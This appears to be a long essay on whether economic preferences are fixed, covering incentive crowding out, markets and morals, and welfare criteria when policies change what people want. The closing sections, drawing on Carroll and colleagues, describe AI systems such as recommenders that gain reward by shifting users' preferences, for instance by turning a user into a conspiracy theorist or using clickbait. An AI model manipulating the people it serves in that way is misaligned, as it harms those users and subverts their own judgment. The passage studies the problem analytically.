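Stigler and Becker would also want to know whether people's circumstances had changed between the measurements. A farmer who turns down a gamble after a bad harvest may just be unable to afford the loss. Some evidence supports their view. Malmendier and Nagel cite research in which changes in wealth affected whether people owned shares, but not how much of their portfolio shareholders put at risk or people's directly measured risk aversion. Similarly, in the financial crisis of 2009, people in the European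 regions where unemployment rose most lost trust in parliament and politicians, but their trust in other people in general did not change. However, a study of Russian regions did find a fall in general trust.

### Fixed in which sense?

These studies provide stronger evidence against stable preferences if "preferences" means what people want from governments, banks and one another. East Germans changed their minds about the state within a few years, and mentored children were still more generous two years later. The evidence is thinner if "preferences" means tastes. The best evidence for a change in tastes is the mentoring experiment and the decline in people's willingness to return a kindness. The research on shares mostly supports Stigler and Becker, who expected changes in behaviour to come from information.

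Behaviour differs across societies even when the rules are the same. Proposers in Lamalera, for example, made very different offers from proposers among the Machiguenga. But the two groups may have had different expectations about which offers their partners would accept, so the games do not prove that their tastes differ.

The German survey bears most directly on whether preferences are independent of beliefs. People who think that social conditions decide a person's chances want more from the state. A preference for state pensions is therefore not a taste in the narrow sense, and new information could change it. An economist who wants to treat it as a fixed input has to know what people believe about pensions and expect those beliefs to depend on the pension system they grew up with.

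Few of these events were policies. A crash or a flood can show that experience changes people, but a forecaster in Lucas's position needs to know whether a particular reform will change them. The division of Germany and the mentoring programme come closest to such a reform, and both are evidence against policy-invariance. But the first was a complete change of political system that lasted 45 years, and the second was a year of personal attention to children of about eight, so we can't learn much from either about how a change in the income tax rate would affect what adults want.

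The assumption that preferences are exogenous is part of a model, so no survey can refute it. Evidence can only show when the assumption will make the model's predictions wrong. It is harmless for predicting share purchases next month, since one more month hardly changes the average of a person's lifetime experience. But it can cause errors in predicting the effects of a new pension system over 30 years, because by then many of the voters and savers will have grown up under that system.

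## Do rewards and fines change the motives of those who face them?

Economists who forecast the effects of government fines, taxes and payments usually assume that an incentive adds to a person's other motives without altering them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption. It is harmless when people are choosing between apples and oranges, but it matters when they have social preferences, meaning motives such as altruism, reciprocity and ethical commitment that lead them to help others even when doing so leaves them worse off.

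Thomas Schelling, who worked for the American President in the early 1950s, remembered Friday meetings that ran into the evening and resumed on Saturday morning without complaint. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings almost disappeared. Perhaps the pay spoiled people's sense that they were doing something important, but it also gave whoever called the meetings a reason to avoid them.

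### How a payment can backfire

Suppose Elena helps maintain a village footpath. Her first hour of work each month costs her £1 worth of effort, the second £2, the third £3, and so on. Each hour is worth £2 to her because the path gets better, and £6 for the satisfaction of doing her share, so she works 8 hours. The council then offers her £2 an hour. If the payment doesn't change that satisfaction, an hour is now worth £10 to her and she works 10 hours. If it halves the satisfaction, an hour is worth £2 + £3 + £2 = £7, and she works 7 hours.

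In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, the mere presence of an incentive can weaken social preferences, and so can its size. In Elena's case,

hours = 2 + s + 6 × (1 − c − ms),

where s is the hourly payment in pounds, c is the fraction of her satisfaction that any payment removes, and m is the further fraction that each pound removes.

| Payment per hour | Satisfaction unchanged | Any payment halves it (c = 0.5) | Each £1 removes a tenth of it (m = 0.1) |
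|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| £2 | 10 hours | 7 hours | 8.8 hours |
| £4 | 12 hours | 9 hours | 9.6 hours |

The last two columns are examples of crowding out, which happens when a reward or fine weakens the social preferences behind the behaviour it targets. If any payment halves Elena's satisfaction, the council has to offer more than £3 an hour to get more work than it got without paying.

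At £4 she works more than 8 hours in every column, so an official who checked only whether the payment had increased her hours would miss the crowding out. To detect it, he needs to know how much she would have worked if the payment had simply added to her other motives. An experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala allows this comparison. They had 192 German students contribute to a group project, in some sessions with a bonus for whoever gave most. Without a bonus, the students gave 37 units on average, while selfish players would have given 25. A low bonus would have led selfish players to give 5 units more, and a high one 25 more. If the bonuses had simply added to their other motives, the students would have given 42 units with the low bonus and 62 with the high one. They actually gave 38 and 53. The high bonus did increase contributions, but only to 3 units above the 50 that selfish players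 would have given.

### Fifty experiments

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected all the economic experiments they could find that test separability. The fifty studies involved more than 26,000 people in 36 countries. Crowding out was common, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes trace it to four mechanisms. Many studies showed signs of more than one.

Twenty-nine per cent of the studies suggest that an incentive may give people information about whoever set it. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one student, the investor, sent money to another. The experimenters tripled the money, and the second student decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine the other student for returning less than they asked for. Students returned less to investors who made the threat, and more to those who could have made it but didn't. Only a third of the investors who could threaten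 a fine chose not to, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who did.

The most common mechanism is framing, in which an incentive suggests what sort of behaviour is appropriate. There are signs of it in about half of the studies. Researchers in 15 societies asked people to divide money with a stranger, first privately and then in front of an onlooker who could fine them for giving too little. The threat of a fine made people significantly more generous in only two societies, and less generous in four. In Accra, they gave 30 per cent less. The fine seems to have led people to treat the division as a financial question rather than a moral one. Across the societies, Christians and Muslims gave 23 per cent more than people outside the world religions when there was no onlooker, but this difference almost vanished when there was one.

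People may also resent a loss of autonomy, which could explain the results of a quarter of the studies. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, an "employer" could either set a minimum output for a worker or trust the worker to choose how much to produce. Workers produced less when the employer set a minimum. When the minimum was low, employers who imposed it earned half as much as those who didn't. Most workers took the minimum as a sign of distrust, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from resentment of control and how much from what workers inferred about the employer.

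Finally, incentives may affect how people learn new preferences, as 18 per cent of the studies suggest. Sung-Ha Hwang and Bowles add one assumption to Bowles's model of sharers and grabbers, in which 60 per cent of people share at equilibrium. Suppose the village pays each sharer a reward of 0.1. The equilibrium condition becomes p − 0.5 = 2p − 1.2, so the proportion who share should rise to 70 per cent. But the reward also gives onlookers a selfish explanation for sharing. If they dismiss one sharer in five as doing it for the money, sharing looks rarer than it is and fewer people copy it. The condition is then 0.8p − 0.5 = 2p − 1.2, and the proportion falls to 58 per cent. Such a change would take years, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that they had no experiment that could test it.

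The opposite effect, crowding in, appeared in 31 per cent of the studies. Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers play a game about harvesting a shared resource. With no fine, they took 44 per cent less than the amount that would have earned them the most. With a small fine, they took 55 per cent less than the amount that would then have earned them the most, and a larger fine made almost no further difference. The fine apparently worked by reminding them that overharvesting hurt their neighbours. Who chooses the penalty can also matter. In a Swiss experiment, mild fines imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on contributions to a common fund, but people complied much better when they had voted for the fines themselves.

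These percentages don't indicate how common crowding out is in the economy. The experimenters chose games about sharing and cooperation, where people have social preferences that incentives could weaken, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say that the results are little guide to shopping or cleaning hotel rooms. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also had to judge which mechanism was operating, because few of the experiments were designed to identify it.

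### Does the effect outlast the incentive?

When an incentive weakens people's other motives through information, framing or resentment of control, their preferences are situation-dependent, and those motives should return once the incentive is removed. If the incentive instead changes how people learn what to value, their preferences are endogenous and the effect should persist. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own move to Italy, where they ate more pasta. If they went back to arepas or potatoes on returning to Bogotá or Santa Fe, their preference for pasta was situation-dependent, but if they kept eating pasta, their tastes had changed.

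*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) applied this test to parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The researchers first counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) whenever a parent was more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four.

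The fine more than doubled late arrivals at the six centres, from an average of 8 a week before it began to about 19 in its last four weeks. The number stayed at about 19 after the fine ended. The other four centres had 10 late arrivals a week at the beginning and 8 at the end.

One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. This explanation needs a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for why parents kept coming late after the fine ended.

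The other explanation involves no change in tastes. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious. Suppose a father values an extra half-hour at 30 shekels. He thinks each late arrival carries a 1 per cent chance that the centre will expel his child, which would cost him 5,000 shekels. He therefore expects lateness to cost him 50 shekels, so he comes on time. When the fine is introduced, he infers that the centre will do nothing worse. Lateness then costs him 10 shekels while the fine lasts and nothing after it ends, so he comes late in both periods.

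The weekly figures fit this second account well. Late arrivals dipped to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine and took about three weeks to double, as if parents were testing how the centres would react. But Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that they can't refute either explanation. The persistence test can't distinguish them, because what parents learn about a day-care centre can last as long as a new taste. To separate the two, researchers could assure parents at other centres that nobody will ever be expelled for lateness, without introducing a fine. If late arrivals doubled there too, information would be enough to explain the result.

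It is also unclear how often a fine has this effect. When researchers later described a similar situation in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they went back to their original answers when the fine was removed. People may not know how they would react to a real fine, but these answers fit the ordinary view that fines deter.

The behaviour of rewarded toddlers is harder to explain by what they had learned about prices. In Warneken and Tomasello's *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, an adult repeatedly dropped things such as pens and pretended that she couldn't reach them. Each of 36 German children helped her five times. Each time, she gave a third of them a cube to drop into a machine that jingled, praised another third, and carried on with her work without responding to the rest. All the children then had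 nine more chances to help, without reward or praise, and had to leave an attractive toy to do so. Children who had earlier received nothing helped 89 per cent of the time, those who had been praised 81 per cent, and those who had received cubes 53 per cent.

None of the children were rewarded for helping in this second phase, so if the reward had been only a temporary incentive, the three groups should have behaved alike. The rewarded children may have helped less because they were holding out for another cube, or because they felt let down by an adult who had stopped rewarding them. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) tested 96 older children and found that those rewarded for sharing equally were later less willing to share when it meant giving something up. They also found that the children weren't just giving less in return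 for getting less. That makes a change of motive more likely, though the toddlers were observed in a single session, and nobody knows whether they were still less helpful the next day.

COVID-19 vaccination provided a much larger test with adults. In Sweden in 2021, Pol Campos-Mercade and colleagues found that offering people 200 kronor, about $24, raised the vaccination rate by about 4 percentage points, from 72 per cent. In California, Mireille Jacobson and colleagues offered $10 or $50 to people on low incomes who were still unvaccinated months after vaccines became widely available, and the offers had no effect. Crowding out could explain the difference, but so could stronger objections among the Californians, who had already turned down a free vaccine for months. Florian Schneider and colleagues later found that people in the Swedish study who had been offered money for a first dose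 were no less likely to get later doses without payment, and no less trusting.

Payment sometimes weakens Swedes' existing motives. In an earlier experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, 52 per cent of female students were willing to become blood donors without payment, but only 30 per cent were willing when offered money. Men showed no such effect, nor did women who could give the money to charity. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, so being paid to get vaccinated may look less mercenary than being paid to give blood.

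### Markets and morals

Markets surround people with incentives, so they raise similar questions. Ultimatum offers reflect people's expectations of how the recipient will react as well as their generosity. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, therefore measured generosity through choices to which recipients couldn't respond, both before and after people dealt with one another. Beforehand, each person made 24 choices, such as whether to keep 7.5 tokens and give a stranger 13, or keep 3.9 and give 14.5. Afterwards, each made eight more decisions about dividing tokens, at varying costs of giving.

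Between the two measurements, some participants bargained ten times with the same partner, some got a new partner each time, and others competed in a market. Carpenter used the changing partners to represent the anonymity of large markets. He found that people were less socially minded in more anonymous settings. Competition reduced generosity by encouraging players to exploit each other, and the market setting also had an effect of its own. This is better evidence of a change in motives than a drop in offers would be, because the effect carried over to a different task. But the second measurement came straight after the game, so the change may have been brief.

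In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people in Germany chose between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse that a laboratory no longer needed and would otherwise have killed. Forty-six per cent took the money. Other participants were paired as a buyer and a seller and bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Seventy-two per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. According to *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a press release from the University of Bonn, whether people chose individually or bargained made little difference when the goods had no moral significance. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

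Luetge and Rusch (2013), in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, objected that real markets operate under very different rules from the experiment's, and that the experiment did not show which alternative institution would do better. Falk and Szech replied that traders see others behaving badly, share the guilt with a partner and, in large markets, tell themselves that someone else would make the deal anyway. The last reason is a belief, and often a true one, but it can't explain the behavior of sellers who traded in pairs, because a seller who refused to trade saved the mouse.

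The two groups also differed in that the people outside the market had decided once, while the traders had played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed this in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* and therefore ran one-round and ten-round versions of both settings in Zurich. Participants could split 20 francs with another person or have the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the percentage who were willing to take 10 francs or less for themselves at the patient's expense.

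| Setting | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41 | 69 | 57 |
| Market | 42 | 75 | 57 |

Comparing one round outside the market with ten rounds inside it reproduces Falk and Szech's result, with 41 per cent outside and 75 per cent inside. But when the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no significant difference.

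Repetition made a difference, partly because of the scoring. Like Falk and Szech, Bartling and colleagues counted each person's lowest price, so naming a price of 10 francs or less in just one of ten rounds was enough to count someone as willing to sacrifice the surgery for that amount. About 60 per cent of the people who made ten decisions outside the market changed their price at least once. Judged by their lowest price, 89 per cent of these people would take 10 francs or less, but only 42 per cent would if judged by their highest, about the same as among people who decided once. Those who changed their price may have felt that a good deed in one round excused a selfish choice in another. The percentage willing to take 10 francs or less stayed roughly level from round to round, so there is no sign that their values were steadily declining.

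Bartling and colleagues leave open the possibility that markets sometimes affect morals. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) reports 45 experiments, designed by different research teams, on the related question of whether competition affects moral behavior. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, but the results varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Any one experiment, including Carpenter's, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

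### What fixed tastes can explain

A defender of fixed tastes could say that the people in all these experiments learned something about a price or a situation while their tastes stayed the same. This explanation fits the day-care centres well, and also the students who returned less to investors who threatened a fine. It can cover other cases if tastes include social motives. A worker who has always disliked being controlled will produce less when his employer sets a minimum, and a woman who has always wanted to be seen as generous may refuse to sell her blood. Jacobs's warning about fitting explanations after the event applies here, but the blood-donor experiment included a check. If women were worried about looking mercenary, the option of giving the money to charity should have removed their reluctance, and it did.

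This defence keeps tastes fixed but gives up separability. If Elena works less because payment makes her look mercenary, her tastes may not have changed, but a council that added the effect of its payment to her old hours would still mispredict how much she works.

Some lasting effects can also be explained without a change in motives. In a Swiss experiment, people contributed to a common fund under a scheme that rewarded those who gave more than others and penalised those who gave less. After the scheme ended, they contributed 26 per cent less than people who had never experienced it. They may have become more selfish, or just learned to expect less from one another.

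A study of Swiss and American bicycle messengers is harder to explain this way. Stephen Burks and colleagues had them play a game in which one player chose whether to cooperate, and the other saw that choice before deciding whether to cooperate in return. Messengers whose employers paid them by performance were 12 to 15 per cent more likely to betray a partner who had already cooperated. These messengers didn't have to predict what their partner would do, and the game wasn't obviously connected with their work. Selfish people may choose jobs with performance pay, but Burks and colleagues found the difference in a restricted sample where this was unlikely. Their result meets Bowles's requirement for a changed preference, though it leaves open whether the messengers would become more cooperative again in a job with a fixed wage.

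## How to judge a policy that changes what people want

If performance pay makes bicycle messengers less cooperative, they may come to like a workplace they would once have found unpleasant. An economist judging whether the scheme is good for them has to decide whether to use the preferences they had before it or the ones they have now.

Welfare economics ranks policies by how well off they make people, which it usually judges by how far people get what they want. This works only if the same wants apply to every outcome. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares changing preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have held so firmly to the assumption that preferences are fixed.

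Suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering closing its centre to cars, which would cost nothing to implement. The average resident is used to driving and would pay £200 a year to keep the streets open. Five years after the closure, she is used to walking and would pay £300 a year to keep the cars out. The closure costs the town £2 million a year if the council uses the old preferences, and is worth £3 million a year if it uses the new ones. Even if the council could perfectly forecast how preferences will change, and so knew both figures, it would still have to decide which to use.

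Economists who assume fixed preferences judge a policy by the tastes people already have. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* gives the example of policies to reduce meat eating, which appear to leave people much worse off if their taste for meat is strong and unchanging. If the taste fades once people eat less meat, much of that loss fades too.

### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

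The best-known dispute on this subject is about firms. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that nobody can defend production as satisfying wants if it also creates them. He imagined a man whom demons seize each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Anyone who found him the goods would deserve applause. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought that firms create wants directly through advertising, and indirectly because people want what their neighbours have. He formally concluded only that one can no longer assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production, and that it "may be the same".

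Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones were probably only food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and Hayek said his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools try to create such tastes.

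Suppose a man who has never heard of orange squash has a satisfaction of 10. An advertising campaign makes him feel deprived, so his satisfaction falls to 7 without squash and returns to 10 when he buys it. A good literature teacher leaves him at 10 without novels and raises him to 13 with them. He gains 3 from the purchase in both cases and might pay the same price, but only the teacher has left him better off than before. Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't distinguish the two cases, and Galbraith was right that sales figures don't either. The example also assumes that we can compare the man's satisfaction before and after his wants changed, and whether we can is the original difficulty.

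Hayek's other argument was that no producer can determine what people want, because each competes with all the others and because the example of friends and neighbours influences people more than any producer does. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could. Competition protects people well against any single brand, but less well against an influence that firms share. Rival drinks companies may cancel out each other's claims about which drink is best, but they all gain if people stop being content with tap water.

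### Which preferences should count?

A council could judge its traffic scheme by the preferences people had before it began. This prevents anyone from justifying a policy by manipulating people into liking it. But it works badly for education, which Gintis made his test case in a 1974 article, *Welfare Criteria with Endogenous Preferences*. Schools are supposed to change what pupils want. A boy who finds poetry dull would pay nothing for lessons that would teach him to love it, so by his present preferences they are worth nothing. The boy's indifference may only reflect the opportunities he has had so far, as Gintis had argued about work and consumption. Initial preferences are the product of earlier schools, markets and laws, so using them favours whichever institutions came first.

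Judging a policy by people's later preferences avoids that bias but introduces a worse one, because a policy can then succeed by making people like its results. The philosopher Jon Elster examined a common form of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the law bars a woman from a profession, she may stop wanting to enter it, and judged by her later preferences, the law then does her no harm. Elster distinguished this from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and come to prefer the country will usually still prefer it when he is free to return to the city, whereas the fox will want the grapes again as soon as he can reach them. Restoring the missing option can therefore test whether someone is content only because it was missing, though a woman who has spent thirty years building another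 life may turn the profession down for good reasons.

Asking people how happy they are does not solve the problem. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge their lives. The woman may report high satisfaction because she no longer hopes for more.

Another option is to judge a policy by people's preferences about their own preferences. A heavy drinker may want a drink and also wish that he didn't, and a policy that reduces his craving serves that wish. Von Weizsäcker objects that this standard treats preferences about preferences as fixed, when a policy can change them too. For example, a strict religious school may teach its pupils to dislike luxury and to be glad that they do.

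Many economists prefer to judge a policy by people's informed preferences, meaning what they would choose if they knew the facts and reasoned without mistakes. This helps when a preference rests on a false belief. If Anna gives up coffee because of a mistaken medical report, her informed preference is still for coffee. It helps less when tastes change. Even if the townspeople knew everything about traffic, noise and air quality all along, they might want one thing before the closure and the opposite afterwards. The economist Robert Sugden has a more basic objection, summarised in Collins's *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*. He argues that economists who try to remove the errors from people's choices assume that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, but don't explain how this agent reasons. In many cases, he adds, the preferences come into existence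 only in a particular context.

Sugden (2004) therefore gives up preference satisfaction as the standard. *The opportunity criterion* proposes to judge economic systems by the opportunities they give people, whether or not those people have coherent preferences. Someone with a wide range of options can act on whatever she wants when the time comes, so the economist needn't predict it or approve of it. *Taking psychology seriously* calls this a step in the right direction but argues that it does not draw enough on psychology. The criterion is also hard to apply, because most reforms exchange one set of opportunities for another. The closure takes away the opportunity to drive into town and adds the opportunity to sit outside in quiet. Neither set contains the other, so the council can compare them only by deciding how much each opportunity is worth, and people would value them differently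 under their old and new preferences.

### When a series of improvements cannot go in a circle

Von Weizsäcker proposes comparing outcomes by asking which of them people could reach through steps they would welcome at the time. But such steps may lead people back to where they started. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote a writer's childhood fantasy of a landscape that changes as one walks, so that one can get anywhere without going uphill. If a man always prefers Paris when he is in Berlin, and Berlin when he is in Paris, he can move every year, improve his life each time by his preferences at the time, and keep returning to the city he started in.

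Preferences that favour the status quo rule this out. If someone used to x prefers y, he must still prefer y to x once he is used to y. For example, anyone who wants to move from Berlin to Paris will want to stay in Paris once settled there. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive, using the word more broadly than Elster does. Fixed preferences are a special case. The townspeople's preferences also meet the condition, since they want to keep the cars while they have them and don't want them back once they are gone.

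With three options, this condition is not enough. Suppose a person ranks them as follows:

| What he is used to | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

He goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A, though he never wants to undo his latest move. Von Weizsäcker rules out such cases by assuming that quantities of goods can vary smoothly, that people prefer more to less, and that the preferences formed by different habits can differ only in limited ways. Under these assumptions, he proves that a series of improvements never returns to its starting point.

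The reason is easier to see if we assume that satisfaction is measurable and that people enjoy any way of life most once they are used to it. A welcome step raises a person's satisfaction at once, and getting used to the result either raises it further or leaves it unchanged. Each time he settles in, he is more satisfied than the time before, so a series of welcome steps can't return him to where he started.

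He also proves a converse. Suppose that improvements never go in a circle, and that people facing the same prices and income eventually settle on the same purchases whatever their original habits. Then preferences must be adaptive, and there is a fixed ranking of outcomes that places y above x exactly when a series of improvements leads from x to y. An economist can use this ranking much like an ordinary utility function, even though the person's actual preferences keep changing.

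A special case of von Weizsäcker's own two-good example shows how the ranking works. A man is used to eating a portions of vegetables and b portions of meat a week. He judges any other diet, with v portions of vegetables and m of meat, by the number

a ÷ v + b ÷ m,

and the lower the number, the better he likes it. His usual diet always scores 2. Suppose he now eats 2 portions of vegetables and 8 of meat, and someone offers him 10 and 4. This scores 2 ÷ 10 + 8 ÷ 4 = 2.2, so he refuses. But he would accept 6 and 5, which scores 1.93. Once he is used to that, 10 and 4 scores 6 ÷ 10 + 5 ÷ 4 = 1.85, and he accepts it. If someone then offered him his original diet, it would score 5.5.

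The fixed ranking in this case is by the product of the two quantities, which rises from 16 to 30 to 40. Judging at the start, the man would reject the last diet, but it is above the first in von Weizsäcker's ranking. To give this ranking moral weight, von Weizsäcker adds what he calls the improvement axiom, which is that people prefer a series of improvements to standing still, even though they know their preferences will change along the way.

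Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, doubts this axiom. It is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone gradually acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Each drink may seem better than the last, even though the drinker would be horrified by where they lead. Vanberg also warns that the ranking could justify coercion. If the third diet is truly better than the first, a government might force the man to adopt it immediately, even though he would have agreed only to a gradual change.

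The condition is also hard to meet. Some people move to Paris, hate it and go home. Von Weizsäcker could say that they had false beliefs about Paris and that their preferences didn't turn against it, but then an economist has to separate false beliefs from changed preferences before she can test the theory. He takes the success of Western societies as "proof" that preferences are adaptive. Elsewhere he offers stable institutions and predictable behaviour as indirect proof, but Vanberg answers that these may have other explanations.

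Von Weizsäcker recognises a further limit, which is that people may settle on different purchases depending on where they started, and can then get stuck. He suggests that the British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of financing health care, but that two of the three would probably be better off with another system they would never vote for. A smoker may be stuck in the same way if reaching a better life takes more willpower than he has. Von Weizsäcker therefore proposes that advertising may be illegitimate if it keeps people in an inferior position that they would otherwise have left. This test allows for Galbraith's worry without condemning every created want, but a regulator could apply it only if she knew where people would have settled without the advertisements.

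### Does the way people form their preferences matter?

Christoph Vanberg points to an alternative that doesn't require ranking outcomes. It comes from another economist, Viktor Vanberg, who holds that people should be free to choose for themselves, whatever an economist thinks would serve them best. In his view, economists can still help by giving people information, so that their choices are voluntary and well informed.

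Malte Dold (2023), in *Endogenous preferences: a challenge to constitutional political economy's normative foundation?*, argues that information is not enough. He cites a 2013 study in which Halpern and colleagues asked terminally ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. Seventy-seven per cent chose comfort care when it was ticked in advance on the form, compared with 66 per cent when neither box was ticked and 43 per cent when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients that the ticks were random and let them change their choices, but only 2 of 132 did. The patients were fully informed and free to choose, yet many of their choices still depended on a random tick. Some may have had no strong preference, but then respecting their choice means accepting whichever option happened to be ticked.

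Dold thinks that von Weizsäcker does better, because he asks what conditions make a preference worth respecting. Von Weizsäcker's answer is competition, in which no single person or organisation has a monopoly of influence over what someone wants. Dold objects that this concerns only people's surroundings. More competition may give a person more options than she can think about, and she may fall back on defaults. He argues that people also need the ability to examine their preferences and decide whether to keep them, and that governments should care about this freedom in how people choose as well as the range of options. A council could use his proposal to compare closing the town centre to cars after a long public trial and debate with closing it by surprise. The proposal helps less in deciding whether to close it at all, since residents might reflect carefully with or without the closure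 and come to opposite conclusions.

The scale of a policy also matters. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that promising ways to deal with changing preferences exist for small interventions, such as a nudge that puts salad at the front of a canteen, but that they fail for the large interventions environmental economists study. It proposes a framework that would keep preferences central to judging large interventions too. A diner nudged towards salad still has most of her old wants and can use them to judge whether she minds. But if a country rebuilds its transport, housing and diet over thirty years, most of the wants people would use to judge the policy will have changed as well.

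### Machines that influence the people they serve

Designers of AI systems face the same choice whenever they train a system to give people what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally. In a standard model of machine decision-making, a system in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the probability

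T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

describes how the action changes both the world and the person. If no way of behaving is best by every reward function she might come to have, the model alone doesn't show what the system should do.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before the change and +100 afterwards. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, which beats a score of 0 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have this kind of incentive.

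They compare eight standards, several of which correspond to those that economists have proposed.

| Standard | What the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the preferences a person has at each moment | it pays to make her easier to please |
| Final | the preferences she ends up with | almost any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Initial | the preferences she began with | they become locked in |
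| Natural shifts | the preferences she would have developed without the system | it can't help her to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | her present preferences, as long as they develop as they would have without the system | often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | her preferences at the next step only | quick forms of influence still pay |
| Privileged | one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | the designer has to choose it |
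| Unambiguous | every set of preferences she might come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as doing nothing | often only doing nothing qualifies |

Even a system that serves people's initial preferences may change what they want. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He will hate the life once he has it, but a system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

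Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. Over a single step, converting Bob is not worth the initial −100. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system will use it and a more far-sighted one may not.

Because θ combines beliefs with tastes, the model doesn't distinguish between a system that informs Bob and one that deceives him. Carroll and colleagues note that the mathematics of the example also fits stories in which the influence seems desirable. A chatbot that helps a depressed man value his life might have the same payoffs as the one that converts Bob. A designer who wants to permit the first and forbid the second therefore needs information that the payoffs don't contain, such as whether the system told the truth and whether the person could have resisted.

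Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, because an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. This is Galbraith's argument applied to AI. Ruan proposes to measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to flourish. That would count against a system that made its users content and helpless, but someone has to decide what flourishing is, and users may disagree.

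Hayek's reply to Galbraith is weaker for AI assistants than for breakfast cereal. He argued that no one producer determines what a person wants, because rival sellers and the example of neighbours also influence her. An assistant that talks to someone alone every day, and adjusts to her responses, may have fewer rivals for her attention than any advertiser had in 1961. It can also influence her wants without determining them completely. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system has an incentive to change a person whenever the change raises its score by more than the score it loses in making the change.

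## The case for and against treating an AI's goals as a separate input

Carroll and colleagues' model lets a person's preferences change, but the designer still sets the system's own objective from outside. AI researchers took this approach from economics. In an early survey, Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote that the economic theory of rationality promised to become as important as mathematical logic for mechanising reasoning. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described the field's aim as building "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Parkes told Harvard's engineering school, where he worked, that the two fields share a language of utility and probability.

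Savage used probabilities and utilities to describe a person's choices, but an engineer can build them into a machine as two separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a program, PlaNet, that works this way. It learns one model that predicts the results of an action and another that predicts how much reward each situation brings. To decide what to do, it generates many possible plans, predicts where each would lead, and adds up the expected reward.

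Suppose a planner of this kind controls the gate between a river and a field. A rice grower gives it a reward of 1 for a flooded field and 0 for a dry one, and a wheat grower does the opposite.

| Action | Chance of a flood | Score with the rice grower's goal | Score with the wheat grower's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shut the gate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

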